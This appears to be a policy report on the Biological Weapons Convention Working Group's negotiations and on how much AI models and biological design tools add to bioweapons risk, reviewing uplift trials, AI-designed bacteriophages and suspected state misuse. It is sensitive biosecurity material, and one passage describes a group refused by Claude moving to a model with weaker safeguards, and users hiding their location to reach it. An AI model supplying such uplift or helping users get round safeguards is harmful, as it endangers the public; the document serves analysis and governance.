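The conference also decided to develop two mechanisms, one for cooperation and assistance and one to review science and advise states parties. It asked the Working Group to make the recommendations needed to establish them. In August 2025 some delegations argued that the mechanisms took priority over the seven topics because states parties had already decided to develop them. Iran maintained that every part of the mandate deserved equal treatment. Governments have also tied the mechanisms to each other. Those most concerned with security tend to stress scientific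 review, while those most concerned with development tend to stress cooperation, so neither mechanism is likely to be adopted alone.

The mandate protects both sides in older disputes. Any measure must support scientific research and economic development and avoid "any negative impacts", which reflects the bargain in Article X. The decision also states that it does not supersede the 1994 mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, the body that negotiated the failed protocol. A government that wants to return to those talks can therefore take part in the new ones without giving up that position.

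The Working Group received 15 days a year for substantive meetings from 2023 to 2026, or 60 days in all, after a two-day organisational session in March 2023. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. The group cannot put its own recommendations into effect, and must adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if states parties request one.

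In 2024, supporters of the two mechanisms tried to use this second route by proposing a Special Conference for 2025. The proposal had substantial support by December, but Russia stopped it on the second-to-last evening of that month's session by presenting a reading of the mandate that the supporters did not share. Thirty-nine states set out their own reading in a working paper, but under past practice a Special Conference would also have needed consensus.

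### How a session runs

A chair and two vice-chairs lead the Working Group. Brazil has held the chair throughout, first through Ambassador Flávio Damico and since August 2024 through Ambassador Meyer. The vice-chairs come from France and Georgia. For most of the process the chair also relied on Friends of the Chair, diplomats who each handled one topic, usually in pairs or small teams. They consulted delegations between sessions and wrote papers to explore where delegations might agree. The Friends for compliance and verification, from the Netherlands and Mexico, suggested in 2023 that any arrangement would have to be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable.

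States put forward their own ideas in working papers, which they can submit alone or with co-sponsors. Working papers matter most early in the process. States submitted at least 26 to the August 2023 session, when delegations were still explaining their positions. They had submitted only one by the opening of the August 2026 session, because by then delegations were arguing over the wording of a common draft.

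That draft began as an "elements paper", which the chair based on the first five sessions and circulated in May 2025. On 28 July, after hearing delegations' reactions, he issued a "rolling text", a working draft that changes as talks proceed. By October he had turned it into a draft final report, which delegations have been revising since.

Formal business takes place in plenary, usually in two three-hour meetings a day. At the last meeting in August 2026, the chair reminded delegates that the proceedings were public and webcast live, according to the United Nations transcript. Much of the bargaining happens outside plenary. When two delegations disagree over a paragraph, the chair may ask them to leave the room and return with new wording. In August 2026 he also moved whole groups of issues into parallel closed meetings, each with a facilitator. On the last day of that session, the Peruvian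 facilitator brought a paragraph on confidence-building measures to the plenary. Iran and the United States asked for more time, and delegates agreed on an updated version that afternoon. Parallel meetings are harder for small delegations than for large ones, because some small delegations have only one person available and cannot follow several meetings at once.

The pace depends a good deal on the chair. In December 2025 Meyer adopted a Canadian suggestion to drop any amendment that only the delegation proposing it supported. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he limited each delegation to three minutes on a paragraph, plus two more if someone proposed new wording. These rules discourage lone objections to single sentences, but a government can still refuse the whole report.

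Delegations use colours to keep track of what they have settled. The current system dates from the December 2025 session:

- Green marks text agreed in plenary.
- Yellow marks text agreed only in informal consultations.
- Text without colour is still open, and square brackets within it enclose proposals that some delegations have not accepted.

At the start of a session, the chair usually tries to turn yellow text green before taking up anything harder. Green text is agreed only *ad referendum*, so it remains provisional until delegations accept the whole report.

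Drafting can be painstaking. In August 2026 delegates noticed that earlier Review Conferences had asked for reports on Article X "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. They checked the other five official language versions and found that all of them meant every two years. Such small ambiguities can persist for years because the original negotiators move to other posts.

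### Who else is in the room

States that have signed but not ratified the treaty may take part in discussions but not in decisions. Other states can attend as observers, as Israel did at several earlier meetings. United Nations bodies and international organisations such as the World Health Organization also attend, along with non-governmental organisations and research institutes.

States disagree over how far these participants may contribute. Non-governmental organisations attended all the informal consultations in the first part of the August 2025 session, and several delegations wanted them to speak as well as submit papers. Russia objects to observers addressing BWC meetings. Those objections cut short the Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 and had reduced the 2023 and 2024 meetings to little more than setting the next year's dates. The dispute matters for a subject such as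 AI because much of the expertise lies outside governments.

### One proposal, from paper to decision

Suppose a government proposes that states parties tell each other how they regulate AI models trained on biological data.

A state submits a working paper to the session of 7 to 18 August 2023, finds co-sponsors, and presents the idea in plenary under the science topic. The Friends of the Chair for that topic include the idea in their papers, and delegations discuss it in August and December 2024. A version of it enters the rolling text on 28 July 2025.

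At the August 2025 session, the proposal meets an objection that several delegations actually raised there. They warned against naming particular technologies in a text meant to last, and asked for "technology-agnostic" wording. To keep the exchange of information, the sponsor accepts a broader sentence that doesn't mention AI. The actual draft report of 1 October 2025 contained a suitable one, which invited states to share their national approaches to "emerging and converging technologies".

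During the first reading of the draft, from 8 to 12 December 2025, one delegation insists on adding the word "voluntary" to a paragraph. Others reply that an invitation is already voluntary. The chair sets the paragraph aside and asks the two sides to consult. They reach a compromise in informal talks in January 2026, and the paragraph turns yellow in the draft. The plenary confirms the compromise during the session of 9 to 13 February, and the paragraph turns green.

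Nothing more can happen to the green paragraph until the Working Group considers its report as a whole, at the session of 7 to 11 December 2026. If any delegation refuses the report, the paragraph lapses with the rest. If the report passes, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference, where CBW Events expects delegations to reopen much of what the Working Group has agreed. The Meeting of States Parties of 14 to 16 December has to set the conference's dates in 2027. The invitation would take effect only once the conference had adopted it, again by consensus, more than three years after the working paper.

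A proposal that needed staff, money or a new body would take longer. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, warned the Working Group in December 2025 that failure to agree that week would probably delay implementation until 2028 at the earliest. In August 2026 the chair warned that if the Tenth Review Conference only started another process, instead of putting some measures into effect at once, states parties might have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032.

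## What can AI add to the danger of biological weapons?

How much harm a delay until 2032 could do depends partly on what AI systems add to the danger in the meantime. Specialists call this addition uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. Uplift varies with the system and the user, so a result for one combination is a poor guide to another.

General language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, explain published science in plain language and help users work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or generate proteins, genomes or other designs. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, cites a count of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019. Most of these tools need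 an expert operator.

A novice lacks both knowledge and laboratory practice, so has the most to gain from a good AI tutor. A trained group has the basics but may get stuck on a specialised problem. A state can hire specialists and build laboratories, so AI is more likely to help it by speeding up research or suggesting new designs. Most published measurements concern novices using general language models.

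### What models know and what novices can do with it

Language models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The American non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

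People using these models may perform worse than the models do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley, reports that novices with language models consistently did better than those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. But on the virology test, assisted novices scored 28 per cent, well below the latest models working alone. The two scores may come from different models, but they suggest that novices often failed to get the best answers a system could give.

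These tests also leave out the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the non-profit Active Site, that tested whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the laboratory techniques. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

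Four of the 77 participants with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests, so the classifiers do not explain the result.

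So few people in either group finished that the trial could not rule out an effect from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent.

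Other measures also pointed to a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concluded that the results gave some confidence there was no large effect.

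The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks without joining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks between sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

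### Why the models did not help more

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the trial's evidence fits this. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone perform a technique, as more helpful than any single language model. Participants who used models a lot did no better at growing cells than those who used them little. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

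In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, later found that bad advice was also to blame. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a planning decision that participants could make at a computer before starting one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their final attempt. Of these, 29 also chose a suitable method, and 12 people completed the task.

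This changes where the novices seem to have failed. Among those who started with a workable plan, about 21 per cent succeeded at the practical work if there were 56 of them, and about 41 per cent if there were only 29. Rodriguez and colleagues present the higher figure as an upper estimate, since people who planned badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who planned well may also have been more careful workers. But some failures that looked like clumsiness were clearly caused by bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

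Bad advice is also the problem that newer models are most likely to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes their study found, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. The estimate of a 1.4-fold uplift may therefore be out of date. However, better advice does not necessarily improve laboratory work, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. It would be a mistake to cite the 2025 result as proof that current chatbots are harmless without safeguards, or to assume that novices' success has risen as much as the models' test scores.

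Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. In the SecureBio article *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term groups together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

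The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, although the organisers had expected that task to depend heavily on unwritten know-how. The later tasks were much harder than they had expected, and very few people completed the whole core sequence. A lack of basic skill is therefore a weak barrier for someone with enough time, but most beginners can still fail when they have to complete a series of basic steps.

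### Trained groups and the developers' thresholds

Trained scientists may gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason their results differ from recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped professional researchers. A trial on novices therefore cannot show how much a model would help a small group that includes a competent biologist.

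Much of the public evidence on experts comes from their own reports. In April 2026, several biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that widely available models had given them detailed information relevant to biological attacks (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The specialists are well placed to judge whether an answer is sound, but their accounts do not measure uplift, because nobody compared what a group could achieve with and without the chatbot.

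AI companies also assess their own models against thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 both companies and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This was a precaution and does not show that the models could give such help.

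Anthropic made a stronger statement in June 2026 in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document published with them. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The statement is notable because it concerns capable groups, about which the novice trial provides little evidence, and because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its model's danger. However, it does not describe the product customers use, which has safeguards.

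Researchers outside the AI companies have tested some of the underlying abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. That month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could assist with a particularly difficult stage of work on a known virus. Both results, like the novice trial, predate Mythos 5, so they cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's judgement on CB-2. The companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in September 2026 that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks.

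Language models may also help less specialised users operate design tools. Lee and colleagues tested seven leading language models as agents, which could browse the web, run software and carry out multi-step tasks. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The agents could run two existing design tools, but most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling mistakes. Models that companies keep on their own servers often refused the riskier requests, or a filter blocked those requests.

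So the need for an expert operator is becoming a weaker barrier, but it remains. Lee and colleagues tested only the early stages of using a tool, and nobody made or tested anything dangerous. They also found that giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve the results, so even an expert might struggle to predict when an agent would be useful.

### Viruses designed by AI

In results published in the journal *Science* on 6 August 2026, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California used the AI design tools Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, the team made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 of them, or about 6 per cent, produced working viruses. The Working Group's chair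 was probably referring to this work when he mentioned AI-designed viruses later that month.

The designs were based on a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Some carried 67 to 392 mutations that their closest natural relatives lack, and one differed enough that it might count as a new species under some definitions. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. This could be valuable for medicine, because doctors in some countries already use bacteriophages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

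The experiment did not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The team worked only with bacterial viruses and left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the relevant training data, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature*. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2 performed poorly when its developers tested it on proteins from human viruses. This suggests that the exclusion worked for that model. Another developer could choose to include those viruses, and Pachamama Radio's *IA genera virus artificial desde cero y revoluciona la medicina* reports warnings that users could get round such exclusions.

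Some specialists doubt that the viruses were very new. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in bacteriophages, argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the models had seen the natural virus and thousands of its relatives, and had produced variations on them. The blogger compares this to a language model reciting a famous poem it has memorised, with changes. On this view, the experiment is stronger evidence of the models' knowledge of one virus than of an ability to write viral genomes in general.

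This criticism is a good reason not to extrapolate from the 16 viruses to an arbitrary pathogen. It offers less reassurance about weapons, because someone who wanted one would not need a wholly original virus. A variation on a known virus with a useful new property might be enough. Even eukaryote qualifies the argument with "not yet" and wants researchers to stop this line of work.

In a commentary published with the study, Inglesby and his colleague Moritz Hanke wrote that generative AI can already compose viral genomes, but that the governance needed to steer this ability safely does not exist. They were writing more about where the technology is heading than about the danger of these particular viruses. Before a design on a computer becomes a threat, someone has to turn it into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it. Governments and suppliers have a chance to intervene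 at each step, for instance by screening synthesis orders, although sequences with no natural counterpart may be harder to recognise.

### What is known about states

There is much less evidence about governments, and much of it comes from their rivals. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) alleges that China's military continued biological and toxin research with possible military applications in 2024 and used AI in that work, according to The Washington Times (2025). The department also claims that Russia, North Korea and Iran are doing research that raises concerns about their compliance with the BWC.

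These are one government's claims, and no treaty body can check them. Even if China's military uses AI in biological research, that would not prove a breach, because the work could be defensive and AI is now an ordinary research tool.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described activity that the company had stopped since December 2025, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. According to a summary by the physician Gounder, *Anthropic report* (2026), three involved changing viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, and two involved toxins. In one case, a group linked to a military research institute asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for help with a grant application. When Claude refused, the group turned to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity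 that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic does not claim to have uncovered a weapons programme. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company does not know whether the research in the military case was meant for weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Some researchers had hidden their location or used intermediaries to reach Claude. Koblentz said secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in countries where Anthropic blocks access might simply want the best tools for their careers.

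The cases show that scientists with institutional backing use general chatbots for sensitive work, and that one company's refusal may only send them elsewhere. They are weak evidence of uplift, because the researchers already had training and outsiders don't know how much the answers helped them. Anthropic states that none of the biological cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, so the cases don't show what a state could do with the company's strongest systems.

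### How far does the danger rise?

Sceptics can accept that chatbots know a great deal of virology, because they argue that lack of knowledge was seldom the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. An attacker would also have to make enough of the agent, keep it effective and deliver it to people. None of the experiments described here tested those stages. According to SFist, experts who worry about chatbots also accept that an attack would still require significant expertise.

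This is a strong argument against predictions that anyone with a chatbot could soon cause a pandemic. It applies less well to a contagious agent, because infected people would spread it and an attacker would need to produce less of it than of a poison. The argument also concerns present obstacles, and the transcript analysis suggests that at least one obstacle in the 2025 trial was the quality of advice, which has since improved.

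Sceptics also argue that governments able to build biological weapons have had reasons not to, and that better design tools do not remove those reasons. A contagious disease can reach the attacker's own population, other states might retaliate, and discovery of the programme would do political damage. AI could weaken some of these reasons, for example if a government believed that AI would help it control an agent's effects or hide the work more easily, but there is no public evidence that AI has changed any government's decision.

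The argument from restraint is weak for a person or small group that wants mass casualties and does not expect to survive or be identified. Such people are few, and most lack the skills, which is why the help AI might give novices has received so much attention. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other governments have to deter.

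Greater uplift would probably raise the risk of an attack less than proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that, if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. That forecast is an informed guess and should be treated with caution, because before seeing the results of the completed trial, the forecasters had expected 27 per cent of novices with models to complete the core sequence, about five times the share that did. Even if the yearly probability remained low, a doubling would be serious because such an outbreak could kill very large numbers of people.

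## Why is AI hard for this treaty to deal with, and what have its meetings done about it?

AI is not one of the Working Group's seven topics. Delegations can raise it under the topic of scientific and technological developments, which the Group discussed in August 2023, in August and December 2024, and in August 2025. Since then, delegations have spent most of their time on the wording of the report. Some of the most direct discussion of AI has taken place outside the negotiations, at briefings held around the meetings.

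### What governments have said and written

States submitted many working papers on science to the August 2023 session. CBW Events reports that delegations referred most often to three, from the United States, Britain and Iran. Among the papers on a possible mechanism for reviewing science, those from Britain, Russia and Iran drew the most attention. States submitted far fewer papers on science to later sessions. Britain submitted one relevant paper in August 2024, the European Union one that December, and Russia one on principles for the review mechanism in August 2025. By the opening of the August 2026 session, the only paper submitted on any subject was Iran's, on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

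These subjects are only a rough guide, because a paper on science in general can also discuss AI. But they show how much work governments have put into deciding how to review new technology of any kind under the treaty.

Before the August 2025 debate, Guthrie of CBW Events used AI to illustrate a problem with scientific review. After recognising that a field has advanced, states still have to work out what the advance means for the treaty. He wrote that some implications of AI were already apparent and that more would probably emerge. In the debate, several statements pointed to the lack of effective scientific review and called for greater vigilance.

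The Group had set aside two days for the subject, but by lunchtime on the second nobody else wanted to speak, and the chair moved on. Attendance had also fallen that day, because many delegates had gone to help colleagues at plastics treaty negotiations.

The recommended measures in the BWC Working Group's draft final report of 1 October 2025 do not name AI. In keeping with some delegations' request for technology-agnostic wording, they refer to "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include it. Under these recommendations:

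- States would keep watch on such technologies and share their national approaches in working papers and presentations.
- They would make voluntary use of foresight and horizon scanning, to get early warning of technologies that someone could misuse.
- The ISU would collect the views of a regionally balanced set of scientific experts, within its available resources.
- A new working group on verification would consider how scientific developments might affect verification measures or make new ones possible.

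Most of this is encouragement. Under the provision closest to a rule on AI, states "should take into account national circumstances" while developing necessary measures against the misuse of biology arising from these technologies. The word "should" applies to considering national circumstances. The provision presupposes that governments are developing the measures, as Article IV already requires, but it does not describe them or set a deadline, so a government could comply fully without doing anything about AI models.

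Delegations have revised the draft at three sessions since then. CBW Events' document catalogue, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, lists a 33-page version dated 27 August 2026. The provisions on technology may have changed since October 2025, and delegations can still alter them at the December session.

### The chair's warning and the side events

Ambassador Meyer gave AI a prominent place when he opened the ninth session on 17 August 2026. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) records that he warned about AI-designed viruses and also mentioned "important opportunities for scientific and medical progress". He said that closing the gap between AI's capabilities and governments' ability to govern them was "precisely why our work here matters".

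He was using AI as a reason to finish the report, and CBW Events does not record him proposing any measure on AI. When the Group turned to the draft, a delegation objected to the first paragraph the chair hoped to confirm. The disputes CBW Events describes from the rest of the day were about older subjects, such as legally binding verification and who may give money to a cooperation fund. That afternoon Meyer said he was "really disappointed" and ended the meeting early.

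Delegates had better opportunities to learn about AI that week at side events than in the main hall. UNODA lists 12 side events, three of them mainly about AI. On the first day, UNODA and AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation, ran a 90-minute simulation called "Outbreak Unknown". Teams of diplomats, who needed no technical background, had to manage a fast-moving health emergency with incomplete information and competing priorities, then discuss how the exercise related to the BWC. Two days later, the United States and Germany held an event on using AI to help implement the treaty.

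On 20 August, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief states parties. The organiser, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, promised an account of what current systems can and cannot do, how fast this is changing and what the evidence does not yet support. The institute also said that frontier AI is beginning to lower the barriers of tacit knowledge and planning. That claim goes further than the 2025 novice trial can support, though newer models do give better advice. The briefing gave delegates access to people who test the models, but it lasted only 45 minutes and took place before the day's formal meeting. The companies would have had difficulty speaking in the formal meeting because Russia objects to observers addressing it.

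The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has worked with the ISU on a longer series of technical briefs on emerging technologies. One of them, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2026), took place online on 5 February, four days before the Working Group's eighth session. On 25 November, less than two weeks before the last session, Khotcholava (2026) wrote in UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

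These events can inform individual delegates, but they do not produce agreed conclusions. A government that learns something there still has to persuade every other government to include it in a text.

### The case that the treaty already covers AI

*The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that the treaty needs no special provision for AI because its drafters chose a rule that would also cover technology they could not foresee. It holds that the ban depends on purpose rather than technology, so it covers gene editing, automated laboratories and AI-designed pathogens when someone uses them for hostile purposes. On this view, AI might speed up the development of biological weapons, but the treaty would still ban them.

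Even the NTI competition paper that warns of an "accountability vacuum" describes the general purpose criterion as a strength of the treaty. The paper criticizes the treaty's implicit focus on diseases of people, animals and plants, and calls for the definition to cover biological damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with computing.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI has made the ban obsolete. But most of the difficulties that AI causes concern how governments could find evidence of a breach, whom the treaty binds, and how quickly its members can agree on anything. The reply addresses some of these better than others.

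### Models and data are easy to copy

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model and run it in private. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. An inspector who finds one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist, and has no physical material to sample or weigh.

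AI has worsened a problem that inspectors would have faced anyway, because biology was already coming to rely more on information. Scientists have exchanged genetic sequences as computer files for decades. According to UNODA's description of one of the August side events, on the biotechnology industry, technical expertise, knowledge services and data handling have become as important as physical materials.

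Until recently, the ability to interpret a failed experiment or choose among possible designs existed mainly in trained people. Governments can keep track of people to some extent, and the VEREX experts included staff interviews among their possible measures. An AI model now holds part of this ability in a form that anyone can copy, though the 2025 trial found that beginners with a model still struggled at the laboratory bench.

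The problem is much smaller when a company keeps a model on its own servers, because every request passes through the company's systems, which can record it. Anthropic found the suspicious research projects it reported in September 2026 by examining such activity. An investigator could learn more about someone's intentions from these records than from the contents of a freezer. But the records belong to the company, and no BWC procedure gives other states access to them. Many biological design tools can be downloaded by anyone, so their use leaves no such record.

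The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) concludes that pathogen lists and facility inspections are increasingly inadequate in an era of AI and new biotechnology. The argument is stronger for lists, because an AI design tool may propose a sequence that matches nothing on them. Inspections remain more useful, since anyone who wants a weapon still has to make the agent somewhere.

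The ban is based on purpose and never depended on a list, so it avoids the problem of lists. The missing evidence is still a problem because a copied file reveals very little about its owner's purpose.

### Private developers and private users

The treaty's duties fall on states, but companies and private research groups build most of the leading AI models. Negotiators faced the same kind of problem in the 1990s. Private companies owned much of the equipment that worried them, and the companies' trade secrets became an argument against inspections.

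AI has made governments more dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Health authorities usually license and inspect vaccine plants, so some officials know what the plants do. An AI developer often knows more about its models' biological abilities than its government does, because it runs most of the tests and sets the thresholds. A government that does not know what a model can do will struggle to decide which preventive measures are "necessary" under Article IV.

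The leading developers are also concentrated in a few countries. The ones invited to brief delegates in August were American and Chinese, and most of the 189 states parties have none in their jurisdiction. These states can punish a domestic user who tries to make a weapon, and a large market such as the European Union can set conditions for selling a model there. The others depend largely on decisions in the United States and China for safeguards built into the models themselves. Because the parties work by consensus, any of them can block a text on AI, but only a few could do much to carry it out.

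Biological attacks by individuals were a concern long before language models. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and investigators attributed the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 because existing treaties did not deal adequately with private groups. AI could extend the danger beyond such insiders to people with less training, though how much is uncertain.

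If more individuals could make biological weapons, governments would also find it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack. A state could blame a private group for something its own laboratory had done, or be suspected of an attack it had nothing to do with. At one of the August side events, the research organisation RAND presented an exercise on how states parties might respond to an outbreak of unclear origin when new technology adds to the uncertainty. Articles V and VI provide for consultation and complaints between states, so they would be of little use to a government that had no idea which state to approach.

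The argument from purpose is weakest here. It can establish that a user who wants a weapon has a hostile purpose and that a company selling a chatbot does not, but neither is a party to the treaty. The drafters did not tie the treaty to particular technologies, but they placed its obligations on the states that join it.

### One model serves many purposes

*Biological Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, notes that AI could transform medicine and also help malicious users develop more potent agents. People have said much the same about genetic engineering, and dual use was one of the main obstacles to verification in the 1990s.

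A general AI model is harder to deal with than older equipment because it has no single purpose. A fermenter stands in one place and has an owner, and an inspector can ask what it is for. But a chatbot may help one person with a vaccine and another with a toxin at the same moment, and someone who saw one conversation would learn nothing about the other.

Legally, the purpose-based ban works well here because it prohibits work on a weapon but allows work on a vaccine, whereas a ban on the model would stop both. But the ban can be applied only when someone knows the user's purpose. A developer has to decide on safeguards before it knows who the users will be, and strict safeguards will sometimes obstruct legitimate research.

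UNIDIR (2026) describes RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools, such as those that design proteins. It is meant to identify high-risk capabilities early without blanket restrictions on research. A scale like this measures what a tool could do, so a high score would not show that anyone had broken the treaty, but it could help a government decide which tools need precautions under Article IV.

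Dual use also makes AI politically awkward for the Working Group. Many developing countries want the fullest access to technology under Article X, and controls on a useful model could look to them like another denied export licence. The draft report often pairs the risks of new technology with its opportunities, as Meyer did in his opening remarks. That wording is easier for everyone to accept, but it leaves open what governments should do when a precaution against the risks would also reduce the opportunities.

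### Few delegations can follow the subject

The one-person delegations that could not follow parallel meetings at the August 2026 session are also badly placed to keep up with developments in AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many delegations have limited staff and resources. According to CBW Events, the ISU's sponsorship programme used money from five governments and the European Union to pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session.

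AI adds to the demands on the delegates who do attend, though it did not cause this shortage. They need some understanding of both biology and machine learning to judge a proposal on biological design tools, and advice that was sound a year ago may be out of date. A country's only delegate may also have to cover other treaties, as the plastics negotiations showed in 2025. Events meant to help delegates can overlap. In August 2026, the AI companies' briefing was held at the same time as an event on laboratory safety staff, and the US-German event on AI coincided with the one on the biotechnology industry.

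A delegate who cannot judge what a technical sentence would commit their government to has good reason to ask for more time or vaguer wording, which could have serious consequences in a body that works by consensus. It is hard to know how often this happens, because delegations rarely admit that they have not understood a proposal. Speakers at UNIDIR's August events stressed that scientific advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats, and recommended short briefs and informal meetings with scientists.

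The general purpose criterion makes the task a little easier, because a delegate does not need to understand how a model works to know that using it to build a weapon is illegal. But deciding how governments should prevent such use requires much more knowledge.

### How fast each side moves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in 2026 that the lead among models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about 36 times in the five years between Review Conferences.

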